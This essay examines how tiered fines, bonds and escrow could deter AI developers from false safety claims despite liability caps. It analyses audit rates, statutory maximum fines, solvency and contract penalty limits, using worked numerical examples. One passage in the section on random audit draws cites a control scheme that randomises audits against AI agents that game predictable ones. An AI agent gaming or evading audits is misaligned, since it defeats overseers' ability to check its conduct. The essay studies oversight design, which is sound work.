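# Tiered sanctions, escrow and bonds as ways to raise penalties for AI developers when liability is capped

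## How a penalty deters: gain, detection and size

Tiered sanctions, bonds and escrow make a rule more expensive to break. A tiered sanction rises with the gravity of a violation, the risk it creates or the violator's record. A bond is money, or a guarantee, that a company posts in advance and loses if an authority establishes that it committed a defined violation. In escrow, an independent party holds that money in the meantime. These devices matter for companies that develop advanced AI because law, contract and a company's own finances limit what anyone can make it pay after the fact. Escrowed bonds for AI safety remain a proposal. Their potential benefit depends on the economics of deterrence, which long predates AI and applies equally to tax evasion and river pollution.

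### The parties and the violations

The developer, the company that trains an AI system, knows more about that system than anyone else. The regulator, the public body that enforces the rules, usually cannot judge a developer's statements unaided, so it needs experts who can examine the system and its records.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems. Publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and much of the rest means little without expert judgment. A description of how a model might help someone build a weapon, for example, could itself help them. The developer's own assurances are not enough either, because the people who assess safety work under pressure to approve a product in time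 for its launch. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, and they count increasing the supply of such auditors without lowering their quality among the most urgent problems. According to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, that report similarly observes that developers often keep proprietary control over key information.

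A developer can go wrong in three ways that matter here. It can misstate or withhold safety information, for instance by announcing that a new model passed a test of its usefulness to hackers when the company had cut the test short to keep a launch date. It can skip a safeguard that it promised or that the law requires. Finally, its system can harm other people. The same conduct may involve all three, but harm is often easier to detect because a victim complains, whereas a false claim about an internal test may leave no evidence outside the company.

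California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, forbids developers from making "any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, as quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A legislative analysis from the California Assembly notes an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. The penalty section, in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025), also applies to a large developer that fails to report a safety incident or to follow its own published safety framework.

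### Fines and damages

California's civil penalty is effectively a fine, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer owes a fine to the state for breaking a rule, even if no one was hurt, whereas it owes damages to the people it harmed, in an amount set by the size of the harm.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that lawsuits by victims work well when victims naturally know who injured them, as the parties to a broken contract do. When finding the violator takes effort, such lawsuits are a poor substitute for public enforcement. A false safety claim is an extreme case because it may not have injured anyone yet, leaving nobody with damages to claim.

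Damages equal to the harm also deter too little when some violators escape. Suppose a developer causes $30 million of harm but victims can prove their case only one time in three. On average, it pays $10 million. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, is to divide the harm by the probability of detection, which here gives a payment of $90 million. Their purpose is to make the violator bear the full cost of the harm, so that it goes ahead only if its gain is larger. There is little reason to allow a false safety claim even when the gain exceeds the harm, so a regulator can simply aim to make it unprofitable.

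### The deterrence condition

Take a developer considering a single false claim. Write g for what it would gain, whether in extra revenue or in testing costs saved. An auditor picks claims by lot, so that the developer cannot know in advance which ones will come up, and checks a share a of them. This is the audit rate. If a check lands on a false claim, it exposes the falsehood with probability d, the detection rate. Multiplying the two gives the chance of catching that claim, a·d. Finally, F is the penalty that follows. The violation does not pay if

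a·d·F ≥ g.

The left-hand side is the effective penalty, the amount a violator loses on average, which may be far below the figure in the statute. Polinsky and Shavell state the same rule with a single probability in place of a·d, and assume that someone indifferent between violating and complying will comply. The product is accurate only if every finding leads to a penalty paid in full. If courts upheld only half the findings, the effective penalty would halve.

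The detection rate falls below 1 because auditors can examine a claim without being able to settle whether it is true. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

F can include losses other than a fine. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) add lost reputation when they apply the model to India's data protection law. Their illustrative figures are a fine of 2.5 billion rupees, a reputational loss of 1 billion and a compliance cost of 100 million a year. With these figures, complying is cheaper once the chance of a breach that the authorities detect and punish exceeds 2.9 per cent. They conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the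 fine. This follows from their figures, because the total loss is 35 times the saving from not complying. Where the gain from a violation is a fifth of the penalty, both the chance of punishment and the size of the penalty limit deterrence.

The condition above lets the violator keep the gain even when caught. If detection also wipes out the gain, the requirement loosens to a·d·(F + g) ≥ g. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses this form, apart from a term for the cost of preparing a report, and concludes from it that checks can discipline reports without being perfect or constant. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with audits of companies that adapt a language model on a client's behalf, gives an example in which an auditor samples 10 items out of 200. If one item is bad, the chance of catching it is 5 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. If ten are bad, 1.45 times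 is enough. If the violator kept the gain, the penalty in the first case would have to be 20 times the gain, so the difference is slight when detection is rare. Assuming that the violator keeps the gain is also safer for AI, because a regulator can hardly take back the customers a company won by launching early.

### A worked case

The following example uses numbers that are easy to multiply, not estimates of any real company's gains or of what audits cost.

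| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Checkable safety claims a developer makes in a year | 200 |
| g | Gain from one false claim | $20 million |
| h | Expert time for one check | 40 hours |
| d | Probability that a check exposes a false claim | 0.8 |
| L | Cap on what the developer can be made to pay per violation | $100 million |
| F | Penalty actually imposed per violation | At most L |
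| a | Share of claims audited | The regulator's choice |

If the regulator audits a quarter of the claims, its chance of catching any given false one is 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent. If it then imposes the full $100 million, the effective penalty is $20 million. That equals the gain, so an audit rate of 25 per cent is just enough to deter. This rate requires 50 checks and 2,000 hours of expert work a year, roughly one full-time specialist for one developer.

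The threshold stays the same if the developer considers making several false claims at once, because the fine applies to each violation separately. Ten false claims would bring in $200 million and carry expected penalties of $200 million.

### Becker's exchange of size for detection

Checks take up the time of scarce staff, while a fine only transfers money, so it seems better to check less and fine more. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gave this argument its modern form. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives. He then asked which mix of detection and punishment minimises society's total loss from offences, catching offenders and punishing them.

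For offenders who care only about the average outcome, not its uncertainty, deterrence depends solely on the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. If the probability is halved and the punishment doubled, they behave as before, while the police and courts cost less. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy for such offenders pushes the probability of conviction close to zero and raises the punishment to match. In the running example, a fine of $500 million would let the regulator audit 5 per cent of claims instead of 25 per cent, keeping the effective penalty at $20 million and cutting the expert workload from 2,000 hours to 400.

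The claim that fines should be as large as possible is a later refinement of this argument. Polinsky and Shavell point out that Becker did not formally consider an upper bound on fines, and that writers in 1979, including themselves, concluded that the best fine equals that bound. In their model, the bound is everything the violator owns. If the fine were any lower, the state could raise it, spend less on detection and deter just as many people. Even with the maximum fine, they find it best to leave some violations undeterred, because deterring them would cost more in enforcement than it is worth.

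Few economists recommend the maximal fine in practice. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so raising F can lower the chance of imposing it. People who dislike risk are easier to deter, but a rare, ruinous fine burdens them by more than its average cost. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best fine can therefore be below the maximum. Early studies of seven felonies in American states, which Becker cites, usually found that offences responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. In his framework, this means that the offenders liked risk. Studies of crimes such as robbery and car theft are weak evidence about how the boards of AI companies behave. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) cautions that AI providers may be averse to risk, imperfectly rational or inclined to coordinate with one another,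 but its model, like most of this kind, assumes none of these traits.

The risk of penalizing honest developers is the more serious objection for AI. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, audits some of them and occasionally flags an honest one. A firm that does not bear the harm of false accusations chooses severe penalties and few audits. A planner who counts that harm audits more and penalizes less, because the harm grows faster than the penalty does. In the running example, suppose one check in a hundred wrongly condemns a true claim. With 50 checks and a $100 million fine, a developer that never lies expects to lose $50 million a year to false alarms. With 10 checks and a $500 million fine, its expected loss is the same, but it faces a one-in-ten chance of a fine that might close the company. Such errors are plausible because experts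 disagree about what a test of an AI model proves.

Deterrence also depends on whether the regulator will keep checking. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, observe that traditional enforcement models take the inspector's commitment for granted. In the worked case, a regulator that succeeds pays for 2,000 hours of checking a year and finds that every claim is true. It will be tempted to cut back, and developers can foresee this. In the simplest version of their model, without commitment, violations rise until the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspector who values the information that inspections produce keeps inspecting for longer, and violations fall, provided that the inspected parties cannot see the same data. Developers must therefore believe the audit rate in the deterrence condition,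 and a budget fixed in advance supports that belief better than an announcement does.

These objections don't overturn the basic exchange. Within limits, a larger penalty does save expert hours, so a regulator short of experts has good reason to want one. But the exchange works only while F can go up. Becker acknowledged that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay, and the $100 million cap in the example rules out the $500 million fine however rich the developer is. If the gain from a false claim doubles to $40 million and F cannot rise, the regulator would have to make detection more likely to keep the developer honest.

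## What limits the amount an AI developer can be made to pay

The $100 million cap in the running example represents several kinds of limit. Statutes fix maximum fines, contracts limit what a supplier owes its customers, and judges refuse to enforce some of the sums companies agree between themselves. These limits, set by law or contract, are liability caps. A company's assets set another limit, the solvency limit, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. The penalty ceiling is the lowest limit that applies, and for the same developer it can differ depending on whether the payment is a fine, damages or an agreed sum.

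### Maximum fines

American states have set low maximum fines. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law, 2026) lists its amended fines. In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), but it also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

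| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

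The state fines are tiny compared with a leading developer's revenue. OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. That is $5.7 million an hour, so it earns California's maximum fine in under eleven minutes. From 2028, all three states will require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. A developer that broke its framework a second time would owe at most $7 million across the three states, or about an hour and a quarter of OpenAI's revenue. In the running example, a $1 million fine cannot deter at any audit rate, because even if the regulator checked every claim, the effective penalty would be $800,000 against a gain of $20 million.

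Legislators chose these amounts after considering much larger ones. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly analysis, and New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, set penalties of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million, the cap in the running example.

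SB 53 does not define a single violation, so a court that counted each misleading statement in a report separately could reach a larger total fine. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk by anyone who trains a sufficiently large model, but its penalty section covers only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with less revenue can therefore break the ban without facing this fine.

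The EU's limit on fines rises with a company's revenue. The European Commission's *Article 101* (2026) sets out the fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind chatbots. A provider with revenue of $3.3 billion in the previous year would face a maximum of about $100 million. If OpenAI's 2025 revenue matched its projection of $13 billion, its maximum in 2026 would be about $390 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's revenue, the limit lags behind the current revenue of a fast-growing company.

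Article 101 of the EU AI Act covers incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. A false claim on a company's website could be fined only if it breached another provision of the Act. The Commission must also show intent or negligence, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum fine depends on turnover, not the number of violations, so if the Commission dealt with ten false answers in one decision, the tenth might not raise it.

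### Protection from lawsuits

None of the three state laws limits damages. SB 53 preserves rights and remedies under other laws. New York's act gives victims no new right to sue, and it lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm. Other proposals would restrict damages in return for certification.

California's SB 813 was the most direct attempt to limit liability. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that developers would have earned a shield against tort liability, the duty to compensate people they wrongfully harm, by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Fathom, a nonprofit that had also turned a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation, backed it. Under this approach, which Ball calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision,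 the state licenses private verifiers that compete to certify developers. The reasoning is that private verifiers understand the technology better than an agency does and can update their standards faster.

Connecticut adopted a weaker version. The governor signed it on 27 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law includes a pilot programme in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. According to BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, a developer can use the verification as evidence when someone sues over an injury or damaged property, but not when the state brings a case. In the deterrence condition, verification lowers the probability of a penalty, because victims are less likely to win damages, but leaves F, the size of the penalty, unchanged.

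An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further than either. It would have removed developers' liability for "critical harms" on certain conditions, including that the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Wired reported that the threshold was death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage, and that OpenAI supported the bill (quoted in Miller, *It's just a bill*, 2026). Anthropic, a rival developer, backed a different bill, and experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass.

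A liability shield is a stricter limit than a cap. Under a $1 billion cap, a careless developer can still lose up to $1 billion. Under SB 3444, a careless but not reckless developer would have owed victims of the largest disasters nothing. When a shield depends on certification, the verifier's standards matter a great deal. LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, so a verifier with high standards risks losing clients. If a lax verifier wrongly certified a developer, a full shield would stop victims from correcting the mistake in court. Connecticut's version at least lets a judge or jury hear evidence that the certificate was wrong.

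### Assets

Even without a legal limit on liability, a company can lose at most what it has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $20 billion of harm, and a $60 million safeguard would remove the risk. The safeguard is worth its cost to society because it prevents an average loss of $200 million. But the developer can lose only $2 billion, so the safeguard saves it an average of $20 million and it has no financial reason to buy it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, credits work by Summers in 1983 and Shavell in 1986 with showing that the company's reachable capital, not the court's award, sets the effective limit. Bauer also cites a 2008 paper by Che and Spier in which entrepreneurs deliberately arrange their finances to keep assets out of victims' reach.

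In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to determine whether this describes the leading AI companies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, though it did not fund the study. He asks whether each company could pay an unexpected $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is roughly the most insurance that any one company can buy.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay a very large sum after a disaster, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Most of what they own is software, know-how and reputation, which lose value in a bankruptcy, and their staff can leave, partly because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between, because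 their survival would depend on whether investors supplied more money after a disaster. Trout thought xAI was more financially secure than its revenue suggested, since it had a supercomputer and Elon Musk's backing.

Trout's figures date from mid-2025, and OpenAI's revenue has since grown severalfold, but revenue is a poor measure of what a court could collect. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. A company losing that much can pay a large bill only while its investors remain confident.

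Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay full damages) is not the main reason developers take too little care. He imagines requiring the heads of OpenAI and xAI to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and doubts that they would behave much differently. The standard model counts only a company's present assets and ignores the future profits it would also lose if it failed. Trout thinks the race for market share distorts decisions more. His employer would benefit from the compulsory insurance he recommends, but this finding weakens one of the usual arguments for it. The finding is limited because the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers will cover, and a pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen could cost far more. Even the largest companies might be unable to pay for harm of that size.

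The solvency limit therefore matters little for fines at present levels, because any developer with $500 million in revenue can pay $1 million. It matters for damages after a catastrophe, and most of all for smaller developers.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurance raises the solvency limit because victims can collect the insurer's money as well as the company's, though it may also make the company less careful. Some of the insurers' money became harder to reach in January 2026, when Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional amendments that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. These policies are the ordinary cover for injuries and property damage. Bauer lists the amendments as CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, and also cites a form from the insurer W.R. Berkley that excludes AI claims absolutely.

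Until then, according to Trout, few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so brokers expected existing policies to pay for most small AI accidents. An explicit exclusion removes the ambiguity. Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout notes that policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one underlying error. If a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

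Bauer estimates how much insurance exclusions matter for companies that sell expert services produced with AI, such as legal research. For 24 combinations of service and country, he asks whether the law or the provider's capital limits what the provider can credibly promise to pay. Capital was the tighter limit in 3 combinations with insurance and in 11 without it. He chose plausible inputs rather than estimating them from data, and he also runs a compliance consultancy. Losing insurance should also reduce what AI developers with little capital can credibly promise to pay, but it would hardly change what a court could collect from Alphabet.

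### Limits in contracts

Developers' contracts with business customers usually limit what the developer owes if something goes wrong. Suppose a hospital pays $2 million a year for a model under a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the hospital lost $30 million because the developer misstated the model's test results, it could recover at most $2 million, unless the law made the limit unenforceable. The limit would not apply to a fine or to claims by an injured patient who had not agreed to it.

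A low enough cap has the same effect as no liability. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, points out that a customer will not sue if the case costs more than the contract allows it to recover. With a $200,000 cap, for example, a customer would not spend $500,000 on a lawsuit. Some legal systems therefore restrict how low a cap can go, especially in standard terms the customer could not negotiate. In Germany, a term that is valid in a negotiated software contract may be void in a standard one.

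Contracts can also move liability to other companies. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a proposal from an organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, objects that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or repair the model. Developers can do this through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If the hospital had agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient could still sue the developer, but the hospital would pay the bill. The developer would have little more reason to be careful than if the patient had no claim.

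### Agreed sums that courts will not enforce

A customer with enough bargaining power could try to write a large payment into the contract. The developer might promise, for example, $100 million for every false safety claim that an auditor uncovers. Courts in many countries will enforce compensation agreed in advance, but under the penalty doctrine they refuse to enforce a payment meant to punish a breach. The doctrine applies to sums that the parties agree on, not to statutory fines.

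The leading English case is *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. As Bauer summarises the test in *Three Ceilings*, a payment for breach is a penalty if it is out of all proportion to any legitimate interest the other party has in performance. The court presumed that agreements between sophisticated parties with legal advice are enforceable. The test covers only payments triggered by a breach, so a clause that adjusts the price may escape it. English courts later upheld a default interest rate of four times the normal rate. Bauer's central estimate is therefore that English courts will enforce three times the actual loss, within a range of 1.2 to 4 times.

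Other countries set different limits. American courts ask whether the sum is reasonable in relation to the loss, and Bauer treats this as a limit of about one times the loss. German judges can reduce an excessive penalty, but not in a negotiated contract where a merchant promised it in the course of business. They are strict about standard terms. For example, Germany's highest civil court rejects such penalty clauses in construction contracts if the maximum exceeds 5 per cent of the contract price. Austrian judges can reduce penalties even in contracts between businesses.

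These limits make deterrence harder. Suppose that a false claim costs a customer $20 million and gains the developer the same amount, and that an agreed payment is the only penalty. If a quarter of claims are audited, as in the worked case, the payment must be $100 million, or five times the loss. If an English court enforced only three times the loss, or $60 million, the auditor would have to check 84 of the 200 claims instead of 50. If an American court allowed only the loss itself, even checking every claim would not be enough, because the effective penalty would be $16 million, less than the developer's $20 million gain.

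Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that the English test does not limit the protected interest to money, and that the interest in the parking case was the running of a parking scheme. A customer could therefore argue that its interest in truthful safety information justifies a payment well above its loss. But Bauer knows of no court that has accepted a similar argument about keeping human experts capable of catching an AI's mistakes, so a developer and its customer could not rely on such an argument in advance.

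### Which limit binds

Bauer combines solvency and the penalty doctrine in one condition. Let v be what the client stands to lose and θ the probability that it can prove a failure after the event. To be compensated on average, the client needs a promise of at least v/θ. The provider can credibly offer no more than its reachable capital K, and courts will enforce no more than some multiple m of the loss. The promise is therefore workable only if

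v/θ ≤ min(K, m·v).

The left-hand side is harm divided by probability, following Bentham. Bauer justifies it as compensation, because the AI failures in his model happen by chance and nobody chooses them. The right-hand side is the lower of the two limits, so the higher one has no effect.

If a provider can pay $300 million and courts enforce penalties of up to three times the loss, a contract with $20 million at stake can carry a penalty of up to $60 million, which the provider can pay in full. With $200 million at stake, the law would allow $600 million, but the provider can pay only half of that. The legal limit applies up to $100 million at stake, which is the amount the provider can pay (K) divided by the legal multiple (m), and the provider's capital is the limit above that. A client that can prove only half of all failures needs a penalty of twice its loss to make up for the rest.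 That is $40 million for the smaller contract, which is within the limit, and $400 million for the larger one, which is more than the provider can pay. Only more capital would raise the maximum penalty on the larger contract, while the smaller one would need a higher legal multiple.

Raising a cap on fines or damages increases what a developer can be made to pay only if the developer has the money to pay more. Raising California's maximum fine from $1 million to $10 million would increase what every large developer could be made to pay, since all of them can pay $10 million. Removing a $20 billion cap on damages would do the same for Alphabet, but not for a start-up with $1 billion.

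The limits may also affect one another. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer models a court that enforces a large agreed payment only if such payments do something useful in the market. If insurers withdraw and providers can no longer back their promises, the payments stop being informative, so the court sees no interest worth protecting and goes back to enforcing only compensation. In the model, the court can continue to do this even after insurance returns. The result depends on his assumption about how courts reason, and no case has yet tested it.

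### Arguments for and against caps

Insurers limit how much they will cover, and Trout puts the practical maximum for one company at about $20 billion. If a developer owed more than that, it would have to pay the excess itself and might not have the money. One argument for a legal cap that matches the available cover is that a developer could then insure its whole liability, and victims would know that the money existed. However, insurance doesn't depend on a legal cap, because insurers can already write policies with a limit. A cap would mainly benefit companies rich enough to pay more than the capped amount, which are the ones that unlimited liability can still influence.

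Nuclear power is the usual precedent for limiting liability. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited nuclear operators' liability because private companies would not build reactors while facing unlimited claims that nobody would insure. In return, operators had to carry insurance, and Congress later added a layer of coverage to which the whole industry contributes after an accident. Operators also work under detailed safety regulation, which partly substitutes for liability. SB 3444 would have limited AI developers' liability with much lighter financial obligations and safety regulation.

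Supporters of caps also worry that unlimited liability could discourage innovation that is worthwhile on balance. A developer receives only part of the benefit when its model helps to find a drug, but would bear the whole cost if the model helped someone to make a poison. This argument is stronger for useful products with unavoidable risks than for false safety claims, which have no social benefit to protect. Courts and regulators also make mistakes, and a cap prevents one wrong ruling from ruining an honest company. That is a better reason to limit fines, which punish, than damages, which compensate people who have been hurt.

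By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Catastrophic harm would mean at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, from one event or over any 12 months. The thresholds for deaths and property damage resemble those in SB 3444, so a careless developer could owe full damages for a disaster under the model bill but nothing under SB 3444. The model bill would also void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer, and forbid liability waivers and compulsory arbitration. Developers that publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone copy and run a model, would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

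The institute mainly argues that victims cannot prove a developer was careless when the evidence is inside the company, and that strict liability removes the need to. European law has moved in the same direction, but not as far. Bauer notes that the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, but that member states must apply a revised directive on defective products by 9 December 2026. The revised directive requires companies to disclose evidence, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, unless the company can show otherwise.

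Easier proof raises the probability that a developer pays, and the ban on indemnities keeps the cost with those who make the decisions. Neither gives a developer more assets. The institute's list of key provisions includes no duty to hold insurance or set money aside, so a small company would remain judgment-proof against the disasters the bill covers. Strict liability also applies only once harm has occurred, so the maximum fine is still the most a developer can be made to pay for a false safety claim that has hurt nobody.

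## Why a fixed cap makes deterrence depend on random audits

### The minimum audit rate

The regulator in the running example cannot raise the penalty above $100 million, so it can only choose how often to check. Setting F equal to the cap L in the deterrence condition, and solving for the audit rate, gives the smallest share of claims that makes a false one unprofitable:

a = g / (d·L).

Each check takes h hours and the developer makes N claims. The expert workload, meaning the hours of qualified human checking that the scheme needs in a year, is therefore

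N·a·h = N·h·g / (d·L).

Doubling the gain doubles the workload, and so does halving the cap. The table applies both formulas to the example's illustrative numbers.

| Gain from one false claim | Minimum audit rate | Checks a year | Expert hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25 per cent | 50 | 2,000 |
| $40 million | 50 per cent | 100 | 4,000 |
| $80 million | 100 per cent | 200 | 8,000 |
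| More than $80 million | No rate deters | – | – |

When the gain from a false claim is $80 million, deterring one developer takes about four full-time specialists. Above that gain, no number of specialists is enough. A developer that gains $90 million and knows it will be checked pays the $100 million penalty four times in five. Its average penalty is $80 million, so it still gains $10 million on average. The largest gain that checking can deter is d·L, and only a larger penalty or a better check raises that limit.

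A regulator short of staff might make each check shallower. Suppose a 10-hour check exposes a false claim only one time in five. To deter a gain of $20 million, the regulator would then have to check all 200 claims, which takes the same 2,000 hours as 50 thorough checks. It could not deter any gain above $20 million, whereas thorough checks of every claim could deter gains of up to $80 million. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving developers a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors. Such an exchange would lower both d and L in the formula.

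The gain from a false claim also varies. Suppose 150 of the claims would each bring the developer $10 million if false, and the other 50 would each bring $50 million. The regulator needs to check 12.5 per cent of the first group and 62.5 per cent of the second, which again comes to about 50 checks. If it cannot tell which claims belong to which group, it must apply the higher rate to all 200, which raises the workload to 125 checks, or 5,000 hours.

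These figures assume that the cap applies to each violation separately. A cap could instead limit the total a developer owes for all violations found in a year, much as the EU's turnover limit might cover several false answers in one decision. If that annual cap were $100 million, four false claims would gain the developer $80 million, and the regulator would have to audit about 41 per cent of claims, instead of 25 per cent, to make them unprofitable. Five false claims would gain $100 million, and no audit rate would deter them, because even auditing every claim would leave a small chance of missing all five.

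### Why gains can outgrow the cap

A false claim about a more capable system is usually worth more, because more customers are waiting to pay for the system and a delayed launch costs more. If a false claim raises a developer's annual revenue by 0.2 per cent, the gain is $20 million at a revenue of $10 billion, and a 25 per cent audit rate deters it. At a revenue of $50 billion, the gain from the same false claim is $100 million. That exceeds the most the developer can be penalised under the fixed cap, so no audit rate can deter it.

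A cap set as a percentage of revenue avoids most of this problem. At the EU's 3 per cent, deterring the same false claim requires an audit rate of about 8 per cent, whatever the company's revenue. But the EU uses the previous year's revenue, so if a company's revenue triples within a year, the required audit rate triples for that year.

The same relationship appears in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which describes a network where strangers' computers run AI models for pay. The network holds each worker's earnings for several days, and a worker caught cheating loses everything on hold. A worker that does more jobs has more to lose, so it needs the same number of audits per day however many jobs it does. For example, if a cheat gains as much as the job pays, an audit detects cheating 80 per cent of the time, and earnings are held for 10 days, one audit every eight days is enough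 to deter cheating. A developer with a fixed cap puts no more money at risk when it makes more claims, so the number of audits it needs grows with the number of claims.

The rest of the formula may get worse too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while limited human time keeps the cost of verifying the result high. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper derives this from assumed cost curves and does not measure the gap. If the model is right, developers will make more claims that matter, and each will take longer to check.

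Verification can also expire, because AI systems and their surroundings change. *The Verification Tax* (2026) studies how much labelled data an auditor needs to confirm that a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It estimates that a successful check remains valid for months in medicine but only hours in financial trading. In the running example, renewing all 200 claims each quarter would raise the workload from 2,000 to 8,000 hours. Auditors can also run out of data before they run out of staff. In one illustrative case based on the EU AI Act, an auditor checking each demographic group would need 1.25 million labels for medical images, but only about 700,000 exist.

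Better systems can be harder to audit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so checking very accurate output can cost more. If this lowered the detection rate from 0.8 to 0.4, the audit rate would have to double to maintain the same deterrence. The paper also gives the example of an agency whose error rate halves while AI-assisted development triples the number of applications it receives. Harmful approvals would then rise by half, even though each review is more accurate.

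### Why the draw must be random

An audit rate of 25 per cent deters only if every claim has a 25 per cent chance of selection. If the developer knows which 50 claims the regulator will check, it can falsify the other 150 at no risk and gain up to $3 billion. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats a predictable audit as equivalent to none against an agent that games the rules, so its control system for long-running AI agents assigns audits at random.

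The developer has to file its claims before the regulator selects which to audit, because otherwise it could be truthful only in the claims it knew would be audited. If the regulator uses its 50 checks as claims arrive, it may run out by September, and a developer that knows the limit can save its false claims for the autumn. The regulator can prevent this by reserving some checks for later in the year or by sampling each quarter's claims separately.

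How the regulator selects claims to check affects its budget. If it runs a separate lottery for each of the 200 claims, it will usually make between 38 and 62 checks a year, and must keep enough experts available for the higher number. If it instead draws exactly 50 claims, each still has a 25 per cent chance of being checked, and the number of checks is fixed. The economics paper *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* studies a harder case, where warning signs influence which parties an auditor selects. It looks for the smallest budget that delivers the target audit rate, because a larger one ties up resources that could be used elsewhere.

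### The theory of costly verification

Economists have studied when to pay for an inspection since at least 1979, when Robert Townsend analysed loans in which the lender can learn the borrower's income only by paying for one. In the basic contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects only if the borrower pays less. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) counts Townsend's paper and later work by Mookherjee and Png among the classics of this literature.

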